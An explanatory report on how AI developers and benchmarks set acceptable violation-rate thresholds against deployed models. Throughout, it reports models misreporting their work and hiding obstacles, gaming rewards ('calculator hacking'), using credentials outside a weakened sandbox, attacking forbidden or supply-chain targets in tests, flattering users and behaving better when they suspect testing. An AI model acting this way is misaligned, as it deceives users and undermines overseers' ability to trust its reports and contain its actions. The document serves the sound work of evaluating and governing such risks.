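# Setting acceptable behaviour thresholds for AI models from deployed baselines

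## What is a behaviour threshold, and what can it be measured against?

A behaviour threshold is a limit on how often an AI model may break a rule of conduct in tests and still be released. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test each new model before release for conduct they do not want, such as lying to the user or helping someone build a weapon. These tests usually find some misconduct, so somebody has to decide how much is too much. A common method is to require that the new model do no worse than the models people already use. A company could instead base the threshold on the harm that each failure causes, or on reasons that people outside the company could accept.

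### From a rule to a decision

A behaviour threshold is the violation rate at which a decision changes, say from release to no release. To measure that rate, the developer starts with a rule, for instance that the model must not claim to have done work it has not done. Its staff then write test prompts, which are messages or whole conversations that give the model an occasion to break the rule, such as a request to run a check that the model has no means of running. A grader, either a person or another AI model with written instructions, marks each response as a violation or not. The violation rate is the share of responses that break the rule.

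Suppose a company's deployed model gives an unacceptable answer in 2% of test conversations, and its proposed successor does so in 1.9%. In a test of 1,000 conversations, that is 20 bad answers against 19. Being lower than 2% makes 1.9% acceptable only if 2% was acceptable to begin with, and the test doesn't show whether it was.

The rate also depends as much on the test as on the model. If the company replaced half of its trick questions with everyday ones, both rates would probably fall, even though neither model had changed. A stricter grader would raise both rates. So nobody can call 1.9% high or low without knowing the prompts and the grader, which is one reason developers like to run two models through the same test and compare them.

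Outsiders may learn little about a developer's threshold, as a recent decision at OpenAI shows. In September 2026 the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor, and that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reports its work to the user. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but does not name them.

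Neither article gives a value for the bar. From the reported facts, it could equally have been the predecessor's score or a fixed level that the predecessor met and Astra missed. The difference would matter for other models, because a model can improve on its predecessor and still fall short of a fixed level.

### Capability thresholds

Much of the published policy on AI thresholds concerns what a model can do rather than how often it misbehaves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, surveys its members' safety policies in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A capability threshold in these policies is a level of ability that could enable extreme harm if the developer released the model without further safeguards. Meta's example is "PhD level proficiency in biology" in a scenario where the model could help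 someone make a biological weapon. When a model crosses such a threshold, the developer must assess it more closely and, where needed, add safeguards such as training the model to refuse, filtering its output or monitoring its users. Crossing the threshold does not by itself forbid release.

An acceptable-deployment threshold then determines whether the model may be released with those safeguards in place. Amazon, for example, judges whether its safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks". Meta rates models as moderate, high or critical risk according to what they could enable in the planned form of release, since a model anyone can download poses different problems from one that stays on the company's servers. The Forum notes that these judgements take into account the model's abilities, the expected strength of the safeguards and society's capacity to cope.

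Behaviour thresholds likewise help decide whether a model is released. They also cover more ground than the policies in the Forum's survey, which concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously against human intentions. A violation rate can track ordinary faults that a capability test may miss. For example, a new model with the same abilities as the old one could still lie to its users twice as often. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk, and that it is a poor one for risks that performance alone does not reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights.

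### Five baselines

A threshold based on something that already exists needs a baseline, which is the system or state of the world that the developer compares the new model with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, describes four possible baselines, and public benchmarks provide a fifth.

*Human performance.* The company could give trained support staff the same test conversations and have the same grader mark their answers. This makes most sense where the model is taking over work that people already do.

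A threshold can be measured against *the world at a fixed past date*. The Frontier Model Forum reports that, as of June 2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before accounting for safeguards. A fixed date keeps assessments consistent, but a developer that holds to it may fall behind less careful rivals. Threats also change over the years, partly for reasons unrelated to AI.

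A new model can be measured against the developer's own previous model. For example, Williams and colleagues cite the UK AI Safety Institute's 2024 evaluation of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. This comparison is convenient because the developer has both versions and can run them under identical conditions. The 2% and 1.9% figures are an example of this comparison.

*A competitor's model.* Microsoft considers how much ability a model adds beyond the tools already available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can observe a rival's closed model only from outside, so it has to guess what safeguards the rival uses. Some companies reserve the right to relax their own safeguards if a competitor's are weaker.

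A threshold can be measured against the reference system of a benchmark, a standard test that many developers run. The benchmark's organisers can choose one or more existing models as the reference, score them, and grade every other model by its distance from that score. Every developer then faces the same comparison.

A previous model, a competitor's model and a reference system drawn from models in use are all deployed baselines. To see how much the choice matters, take the successor's 1.9% and give the other baselines invented scores on the same test:

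| Baseline | Violation rate | Is 1.9% "no worse"? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained human staff | 0.5% | No |
| Best model on sale in 2023 | 6% | Yes |
| Developer's previous model | 2% | Yes |
| Competitor's current model | 1.2% | No |
| Benchmark's reference system | 3% | Yes |

The successor is the same in every row. A company that could pick its baseline after seeing the results would usually find one that its model beats. This worry has some basis in practice, since Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use a mixture of baselines and that companies don't share a common one.

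### Absolute and marginal risk

Williams and colleagues define absolute risk as the total amount of risk and marginal risk as the difference in risk relative to a baseline:

marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk in the baseline

On this definition, every baseline in the table, including the 2023 one, yields its own marginal risk. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term more narrowly. It contrasts fixed historical standards with "marginal risk assessments", which compare a model with what the surrounding world already makes possible at the time. The broader usage is clearer, because measuring risk against the 2023 baseline is also a comparison.

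Marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk. Williams and colleagues explain that catastrophic outcomes are rare, depend on context and leave little evidence for estimating their probability, while a comparison can be informative even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. The Forum contrasts AI with older industries such as nuclear power, where engineers can often use historical failure rates of components. AI developers rely mostly on qualitative judgement, and any numbers they have often come from experts' estimates.

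Comparison helps when test conversations are harder than real ones by an unknown amount. Suppose each model's violation rate in the test is *k* times its rate in real use. The successor's real rate is then 1.9% divided by *k*, which could be almost anything because *k* is unknown. But the ratio of the two models' real rates is 1.9/2, or 0.95, because *k* cancels.

*k* cancels out only if it is the same for both models. If the company trained the successor on prompts much like those in the test, the successor will look better in the test than it behaves elsewhere. *k* can also differ if people use the successor for new kinds of work. For example, an old model that only answered questions and a new one that also sends emails and edits files can score the same on a question-and-answer test but behave very differently in use.

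Even when rates are compared soundly, a rise in the total number of unacceptable answers can go unnoticed. Suppose, for simplicity, that the test rates hold in real use, that the old model handled a million conversations a month and that the better product attracts two million. The successor passes a test of "no worse than before" because its rate is slightly lower, but the number of unacceptable answers nearly doubles, from 20,000 to 38,000 a month. Small accepted increases can also add up from one model to the next, a pattern known as risk creep.

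Developers' written limits can likewise be relative or absolute. A relative threshold depends on how another system behaves, as in "no more violations than the previous model". An absolute threshold is a fixed value that holds whatever other systems do. For example, Ziosi and colleagues quote a US aviation threshold under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. That limit would stay the same if existing aircraft began to fail more often. A fixed value can still be based on a deployed system. If a company writes "at most 2%" into its policy because its current model scores 2%, the threshold is absolute in form but derived from the deployed baseline.

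### Control limits and specification limits

Two long-standing terms from industrial quality control apply to behaviour thresholds. Control limits describe what a process normally does, while specification limits describe what the users of its product need.

*Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I*, a textbook chapter on the charts that engineers use for this purpose, explains control limits with an eleven-year-old's science project. Patrick Nolan recorded when his school bus arrived each morning. The average was about 8:19, and the control limits, three standard deviations either side, were roughly 8:10 and 8:27. The bus came later than the upper limit on two mornings, one when the door opener had broken and one when there was a new driver. The chart separated the ordinary scatter of arrival times from days when something unusual had happened.

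Patrick could not tell from the recorded mornings, however many there were, whether 8:19 was early enough to get him to school on time. He would also have needed to know when the school bell rang. More generally, according to the chapter, control limits come from observed data, specification limits come from someone who knows the customer's needs, and the two are unrelated.

*Statistics for Quality*, a chapter of a standard statistics textbook, describes a factory that waterproofs jackets. Its process is stable, with a mean water resistance of 2,750 mm and a standard deviation of about 384 mm. The buyer first asks for jackets between 1,000 and 4,000 mm, then narrows the range to 1,500 to 3,500 mm to get more uniform jackets. If the readings follow a normal distribution, as the chapter assumes, the share of jackets outside the range rises from about 0.06% to about 2.6%. The process has not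 changed and is still in control, but it no longer meets the buyer's requirements.

Engineers express the fit between process and requirement as a capability index (a usage unrelated to the capability thresholds of AI policy). For a requirement with only an upper limit, as with a violation rate, NIST's *What is Process Capability?*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US standards agency, gives

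C = (U − μ) / 3σ

where μ is the mean of the process, σ its standard deviation and U the upper specification limit. NIST wants an index of at least 1. The data provide μ and σ, while U has to come from outside. Now suppose that an engineer has no outside requirement and uses the upper control limit in its place. On a chart of single measurements, like Patrick's, that limit is μ + 3σ. The index becomes 3σ/3σ, which equals 1 for any process at all. A bus that reliably came an hour late would pass.

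A deployed baseline provides the equivalent of control limits. If the company ran its old model through many fresh tests of 1,000 conversations each, the measured rate would vary by chance between about 0.7% and 3.3%, by the usual three-standard-deviation rule for proportions. A result of 1.9% is therefore unremarkable, but a result of 6% would be a useful alarm. *NIST/SEMATECH Engineering Statistics Handbook Chapter 6* (Prins) describes statistical process control as comparing what is happening today with what happened before to guarantee that the process has not degraded. A developer has good reason to want that guarantee for a new model.

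The analogy is loose because a control chart follows a single process through time, while a successor model is more like a new machine. In one of the exercises in *Statistics for Quality*, a factory buys a new labelling machine and the engineers calculate new control limits for it. The old limits can show that the new machine behaves differently, but they are not a standard it has to meet.

The dispute over deployed baselines is about whether they can also serve as specification limits. The quality-control literature gives this idea limited support. *Statistics for Quality* concedes that for things like data-entry errors there may be no "correct value" to aim for, and in that case it centres the chart on the process's own past average. That is a rule for drawing the chart, though, and the same chapter warns that a process in control may still turn out unsatisfactory products. Control limits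 also involve human choice. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* calls the customary risk of about two false alarms in a thousand arbitrary and leaves the choice to the programme's managers. They are choosing the risk of searching for a fault that does not exist, which has no bearing on whether the product harms anyone.

People's continued use of the 2% model is some evidence that it meets their needs, which supports using it as a baseline. This applies particularly to faults that users notice and can weigh against the product's benefits. The evidence is much weaker for lies that users never discover, and weaker still when an answer harms someone other than the person who asked for it.

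## How do developers use the models they already sell to judge a new one?

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card with the results of the model's safety tests. Most of these results appear beside the scores of the company's earlier models on the same test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), for example, compares the new model mainly with GPT-5.2 Thinking, because no GPT-5.3 Thinking exists.

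OpenAI publishes no pass mark with these comparisons, so a reader can see whether the new model did better or worse than its predecessor, but not how bad a score would have to be to stop the release. OpenAI comes closest to a decision rule in the GPT-5.4 card, where it explains that it would have investigated further and made its assessment more cautious if the most safety-relevant categories had deteriorated more. That is a much weaker commitment than one to hold the model back.

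OpenAI does publish numbers for dangerous abilities. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model has to find the errors in laboratory procedures. Twelve scientists with PhDs also took the test, and OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. OpenAI therefore judges the model's skill in biology against human experts, although it judges misconduct against the previous model.

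### Production Benchmarks

OpenAI's main test for forbidden content is Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations taken from real use of its products. OpenAI concentrated on cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. Each new model replies to every conversation, and another AI model grades the replies.

The score, which OpenAI calls not_unsafe, is the share of replies that contain nothing its policies forbid, so a score of 0.96 means that 4% of replies violated them. OpenAI tests the model without the filters and other safeguards used in ChatGPT.

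The set replaced an older one that had become saturated, meaning that models scored too close to perfect for the results to distinguish them well. Almost any new model scores "no worse" than the old one on such a test. OpenAI still included both sets in the GPT-5 card of August 2025, but said it would soon drop the older one. The newer set has longer conversations with several rounds of messages, and OpenAI designed it to produce lower scores.

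The GPT-5.5 Instant card, from May 2026, gives scores for four successive models. The table converts them to violation rates, so lower is better. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from GPT-5.3 Instant.

| Category | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 7.9% | 4.1% | 7.5% | 6.6% |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 9.3% | 5.3% | 7.3% | 4.3% |
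| Extremism | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Hate | 7.7% | 14.8% | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Self-harm | 16.4% | 6.4% | 11.6% | 12.2% |
| Gore | 15.6% | 23.4% | 13.3% | 29.7%* |
| Sexual content | 6.8% | 6.0% | 14.3% | 19.4%* |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.6% | 9.2% | 15.5% | 19.0% |

The new model's violation rate fell from 7.3% to 4.3% for nonviolent illicit behaviour but rose from 13.3% to 29.7% for gore. OpenAI describes the model as comparable to its predecessor in every category except gore and sexual content. OpenAI added a safeguard outside the model to keep graphic sexual material from reaching users, but the only extra protection against gore that it mentions is for users it believes to be under 18.

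"Comparable" here means that OpenAI found no statistically significant difference, which does not show that the models are equally safe. The violation rate rose more for hate than for sexual content, but only the rise for sexual content was statistically significant.

OpenAI tests for significant changes only against the immediately preceding model, which hides a longer decline. On hard cases, the violation rate for sexual content involving minors rose at each of three steps, from 7.6% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 19.0% for GPT-5.5 Instant, yet the last model still passed as comparable to its predecessor. Readers can see the decline only because OpenAI put all four models in one table. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable because its policies, graders and test sets change. It therefore reruns the older models for each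 card, which makes comparisons within a card fairer but leaves outsiders without a continuous record.

A test made of an old model's failures also favours the new model. Suppose the company with the 2% model builds its next test from the 20 conversations out of 1,000 that the model got wrong. The model's successor also gets 20 of the 1,000 wrong, but only ten of them are the same conversations. If the old model repeats its mistakes, it fails all 20 conversations in the new test, while the successor fails ten. The successor looks twice as good because the test leaves out the ten conversations that only the successor got wrong.

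OpenAI acknowledges a version of this effect in the Astra card. One of its tests uses a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse. OpenAI expected its older models to do badly because the prompts were designed to defeat them. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that was not used in Astra's training.

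### Anthropic's comparisons

Anthropic reports its results similarly. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September, rates the model as broadly comparable to Claude Opus 5 on its standard safety tests. In long conversations, however, the new model improved on requests about biological weapons but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. It also gave slightly fewer harmless answers to single requests, mainly those about illegal substances.

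Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, and switched off the extra safeguards it uses in its products. Of the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security work and refused malicious requests least often. These results are probably connected, since a model that refuses fewer requests of one kind tends to refuse fewer of other kinds too. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm the additional help with malicious requests does, which a comparison with Opus 5 can't measure.

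Anthropic has also released models despite a worse overall judgement of risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from three weeks earlier, raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic released its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test of whether the model respects the limits of its sandbox, a closed computing environment. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and gave the model more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which it could solve only by escaping. The table shows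 the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 is a large improvement on its direct predecessor, Mythos 5.1, but differs from Opus 5.5 by only 0.2 percentage points, or about four of the 1,800 scenarios. A rule of "no worse than the predecessor" would have allowed Mythos 5.2 to escape in up to 20% of scenarios, although Anthropic was already selling a model that did so in 3.3%.

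The comparison has another weakness. Both new models said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic accepts this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, some of its improvement may appear only in tests, and then the *k* in the earlier calculation would no longer cancel out.

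Even Anthropic's capability thresholds leave room for judgement about how much capability is too much. The blogger thezvi objects in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company reports rising scores on biology tests and concludes that they are not yet high enough, without making clear what kind of score would be. He agrees with the conclusion in this case.

### From test rates to rates in use

Violation rates in Production Benchmarks are far higher than in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.790 on the harassment category in a table that OpenAI published with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, which is a violation rate of 21%. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI had estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs in ordinary traffic would comply with its policy in that category. That is a violation rate of about 0.05%, roughly 450 times lower.

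The gap is not a defect in a test meant to find hard cases. But OpenAI researchers led by Marcus Williams (not the Williams of the GovAI brief on competitors) have found that hard cases are a poor guide even to whether a fault will become more or less common. Their paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, proposes that developers instead use the new model to replay real conversations.

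The researchers start with a random sample of recent, de-identified conversations between users and the deployed model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. They then run an automated search for kinds of misconduct that nobody has yet listed and use AI graders to count instances of known kinds. If the company releases the model, the researchers apply the same graders to its real traffic and compare the results with the pre-release forecast.

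In symbols, let *r*(X→Y) be the share of replies with a given fault when model X continues conversations from the traffic of model Y. The researchers use *r*(X→Y) as their forecast of *r*(X), the share once X itself is in use. They measure the error as a factor:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

A forecast of half the true rate and a forecast of double the true rate both have an error of 2.

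The team tested the method on releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misconduct before looking at the real rates, although the forecasts used a method they had revised after the model's release. They made the other forecasts in retrospect.

Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the real rate of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The hard-case tests from OpenAI's system cards were right in 7 of the same 13 (54%), which is about chance. The sample is small and covers only forbidden content, because the hard-case tests had no scores for faults such as deception. Still, the result is a reason for concern about setting thresholds from hard cases, since a new model could score better than its predecessor on such a test and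 then misbehave more often in use.

Replay was less good at forecasting exact rates, with estimates generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward signal in training that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay and the real product, such as in how tools behaved. If the replay had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

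A much simpler forecast, which assumed each fault would stay as common as it had been with the previous model, did as well on average. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 faults, and 8 of those were among the 11 faults whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. So a deployed model's rate in real use is a good first guess at its successor's, but it is least reliable when the successor behaves differently, which is what a release test needs to catch.

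A forecast that can be off by a factor of two is too imprecise to show a fall from 2% to 1.9%, which is a change by a factor of only about 1.05. The company with the 2% model would do better to replay the same conversations with both models, because errors that affect the two equally would then cancel.

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by having each model continue 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The models used simulated tools. An AI monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting stored data without approval, in 73 of Sol's attempts (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%). Minor misconduct was also less common with Astra, but Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did.

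Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that the task might be a test in 9.6% of these attempts, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra was behaving well only because it was being tested, though a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. OpenAI treats the result more as evidence about internal use than about public use, where tasks differ.

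Outsiders can't replay a developer's private conversations, but they can use public ones. OpenAI sampled roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and had five of its models continue them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that the resulting forecasts were weaker than those from private data but still informative. An independent group could therefore apply the same test to several companies' models.

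### Comparisons and release decisions

A comparison with the deployed model covers only the behaviour that the developer measures. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The next month, the company explained that its usual pre-release tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and it released the update.

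A more precise comparison on the existing tests would not have helped. The fault may even have improved the update's results in the user trial, since people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI afterwards promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when its only evidence was proxy measures or testers' impressions. That commitment is firmer than a comparison table, but it sets no threshold. The replay method's search for unlisted misconduct is a partial remedy, provided that the auditing system can detect the faults it encounters.

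Two tests of similar behaviour ranked GPT-6 Astra and Sol in opposite order. In one, OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking exercises and placed a second, forbidden target nearby. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded from this and other tests that Astra was the better aligned model, and released it on 3 September 2026.

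The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built another test of whether a model stays within its task. It gave Astra difficult security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated all the tools, so no real systems were at risk. AISI reported on 28 September that Astra carried out unsanctioned simulated supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a version of Astra without its cybersecurity filters did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

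These rates depend heavily on the instructions. In the Astra card, OpenAI gives a lower AISI figure of 60 out of 499 samples, or 12%, for instructions that did not mention internet access. This fell to 2 out of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. Astra also often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and AISI does not yet know how far this influenced its actions. The rates therefore can't be read as the chance of an attack in real use, but they are useful as evidence that Astra was worse than Sol under conditions that OpenAI's own tests had not covered.

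Whether Astra was "no worse" than Sol depends on how a developer combines its tests. Astra failed if a new model must match the old one on every test, but passed comfortably if it only has to do better on most of them. A company that adopts a relative threshold has to choose between these rules, or decide which kinds of misconduct cannot be offset by improvements elsewhere.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over how well the model stayed within its authorisation and how it reported its work. OpenAI has not published the standard behind that decision, and its next release makes the standard harder to infer. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has a section on "blocker deception". In passages from the card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the new models matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting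 their work.

OpenAI therefore released GPT-6.2 even though it did worse than its predecessor on one measure of honest reporting. Weeks earlier, the company had held back another model, GPT-6.1, partly because of how it reported its work. The decline may have been smaller this time, or GPT-6.1's main failing may have been that it exceeded its authorisation. Either way, a worse score than the predecessor's was not enough on its own to stop the release of GPT-6.2. thezvi doubts that matching the predecessor is good enough. He expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve, so he thinks equal scores mean that developers are losing ground.

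Comparison with the old model worked well in one case from the same release. SecureBio, an outside group that studies biological risks, describes its tests in the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It switched off the separate filters and asked an early version of the new model for help in evading biological screening. GPT-6 Astra had generally refused such requests without the filters, but the new version rarely did. SecureBio sent its preliminary findings to OpenAI on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every request before the November release. With all the production safeguards on, every version had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the change.

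## How does a public benchmark turn existing models into a passing grade?

Unlike most system cards, a public benchmark can come with a published rule for turning a violation rate into a grade. The clearest example is AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and academics.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the benchmark, which grades systems to help people without technical training answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to release or buy a system. MLCommons doesn't name a pass mark, but the middle grade, Good, is the natural choice because MLCommons' results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, describes it as a competitive level of safety given the present state of the art.

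### Prompts and evaluator

AILuminate covers twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, self-harm, hate, defamation and privacy. The official test has 1,000 prompts for each category, or 12,000 in all. Some are plain requests for something harmful, and others include a simple excuse, such as a claim that the user is a safety researcher. Each prompt is a single message, and the system replies once.

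MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't train their models on them. Developers can practise on a second set of 12,000 prompts from the same pool.

A group of AI models then marks each reply as a violation or not, and people check a small share of the marks. MLCommons doesn't reveal which models it uses, because a developer could build the same models into its product as a filter and get a perfect score without the product being perfectly safe. The written standard the models apply is public, and it can be lenient. Medical or legal advice passes if it carries a disclaimer, even if the advice is wrong.

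### From a violation rate to a grade

AILuminate divides the system's violation rate by that of a reference system:

S* = system's violation rate / reference system's violation rate

Four of the five grades depend on S*. The fifth, Excellent, always requires a violation rate of 0.1% or less. The table shows what the grades mean for two invented reference systems.

| Grade | Rule | Reference at 2% | Reference at 0.5% |
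|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of 0.1% or less | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | S* of 0.5 or less | Up to 1% | Up to 0.25% |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 | Between 1% and 3% | Between 0.25% and 0.75% |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to below 3 | 3% to below 6% | 0.75% to below 1.5% |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more | 6% or more | 1.5% or more |

The successor model's violation rate is 1.9%. Against a 2% reference, its S* is 1.9/2, or 0.95, so it is graded Good. On the official test, that rate would mean 228 bad replies, while Excellent allows at most 12.

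The Good band is wide. If the successor's rate had been 2.9%, its S* would have been 1.45, and it would still have been graded Good despite misbehaving almost 50% more often than the old model. A company that promised only to keep its grade could therefore release a worse model without breaking its promise.

AILuminate grades a system on each hazard separately and on all its replies together, and the overall grade can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the reference gives bad replies 2% of the time on every hazard, while a system does so 1% of the time on eleven hazards and 24% of the time on the twelfth. The system's grade on the twelfth hazard is Poor, with an S* of 12. But with 1,000 replies per hazard, it gives only 350 bad replies out of 12,000, or 2.9%, so its overall grade is Good. The trial version of the benchmark, v0.5, used a system's worst hazard grade as its overall grade, to reduce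 the risk of overstating the system's safety.

### Why the grades are relative

Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explain how the consortium arrived at this method in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*. They note that a violation rate of 5% doesn't by itself show whether a system is dangerous. Their working group considered dozens of ways to turn rates into grades, most of them versions of three ideas.

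Fixed cut-offs are easy to understand, but the group had little evidence for where to set them. Ranking the systems avoids that problem, but the ranks depend on which systems are tested, so a safe system can rank low if the others are safer. Comparing systems with a reference model sets a standard that existing technology can meet and allows the threshold to differ between hazards. The group chose this method for most grades and added one fixed cut-off for the top grade.

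In v0.5, the reference's violation rate ranged from 0.3% for weapons of mass destruction to 3.0% for sex-related crimes. A system with a 1.2% rate in both categories would therefore get the worst grade for weapons (four times the reference rate) and the second-best grade for sex-related crimes (less than half the reference rate).

The stricter threshold for weapons came from how existing models performed, not from how much harm a weapon can do, though it seems right. The same method set a looser threshold for child sexual exploitation (the reference's rate was 0.9%) than for nonviolent crime (0.7%). Yet Vidgen and colleagues give child abuse material as an example of an extremely high risk when they explain why fixed cut-offs would probably have to vary.

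The fixed cut-off of 0.1% has little justification. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general purpose AI chat model*, the results page for v0.5, describes it as "a very high degree of reliability". Ghosh and colleagues call it the "current ideal" and explain that they set it beyond the reach of existing systems to encourage progress. That reason supports a demanding target, but it would support 0.05% or 0.2% about as well. The cut-off is also the same for every hazard, so a system can be graded Excellent on defamation and on weapons with the same violation rate.

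### Choosing the reference system

For v0.5, MLCommons chose three open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training, whose number is a rough measure of its size). It selected them for strong performance on general tasks, not for safety. Vidgen and colleagues used three models to reduce the bias that could come from relying on one. For each hazard, the reference was whichever of the three did worst.

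Version 1.0 instead chooses its reference systems for safety. It takes the two "accessible" systems that do best on AILuminate itself and uses the higher of their two violation rates as the reference rate. Accessible systems are those with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. Ghosh and colleagues wanted the reference systems to be well tuned for safety but also widely available, so that a good grade would not require the largest and most expensive technology.

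They also wanted at least two accessible systems to earn Good or better, and the formula guarantees this because the worse of the two has an S* of exactly 1 and the better one has an S* of 1 or less. But the guarantee holds however badly the models behave. If the two safest small models broke the rules in 30% of replies, both would still earn at least Good.

Taking the worse score for each hazard makes the reference more lenient than it may appear. Suppose one model has a violation rate of 1% on hate and 3% on privacy, and the other has 3% on hate and 1% on privacy. Each averages 2%, but the combined reference is 3% on both hazards. A new system with a rate of 3% on each would be graded Good on both, although neither reference model performs that badly overall.

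MLCommons changed the reference again in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026). The benchmark gave each system a set of harmful requests in plain form and then the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks. The reference is the second-best accessible system on the plain requests, and the benchmark grades both sets of results against it so that the two grades are comparable.

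A fixed reference rate matters because a moving one could hide the effect of the attacks. Suppose a system's violation rate rises from 1.9% on plain requests to 6.5% under attack. Against a fixed reference rate of 2%, the system falls from Good to Poor. If the reference rate also rose to 6% under attack, the system would stay Good, with an S* of about 1.1.

The size limit for an accessible system also rose to 31 billion parameters. Maple and colleagues don't name the reference, but only three of the eight systems they tested were accessible. If the reference was one of those three, it was the middle one, so adding or removing one model could have changed every relative grade. For example, MLCommons counted Google's Gemma 4 31B as a large system, but a slightly higher size limit would have made it a candidate for the reference.

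### What the published grades show

MLCommons' English results for version 1.0 cover 15 systems, all from 2024:

| Grade | Number of systems | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0 | None |
| Very Good | 4 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9b, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | 8 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 (two sizes), Phi 3.5 Mini, and Ministral 8B and Mistral Large with a filter |
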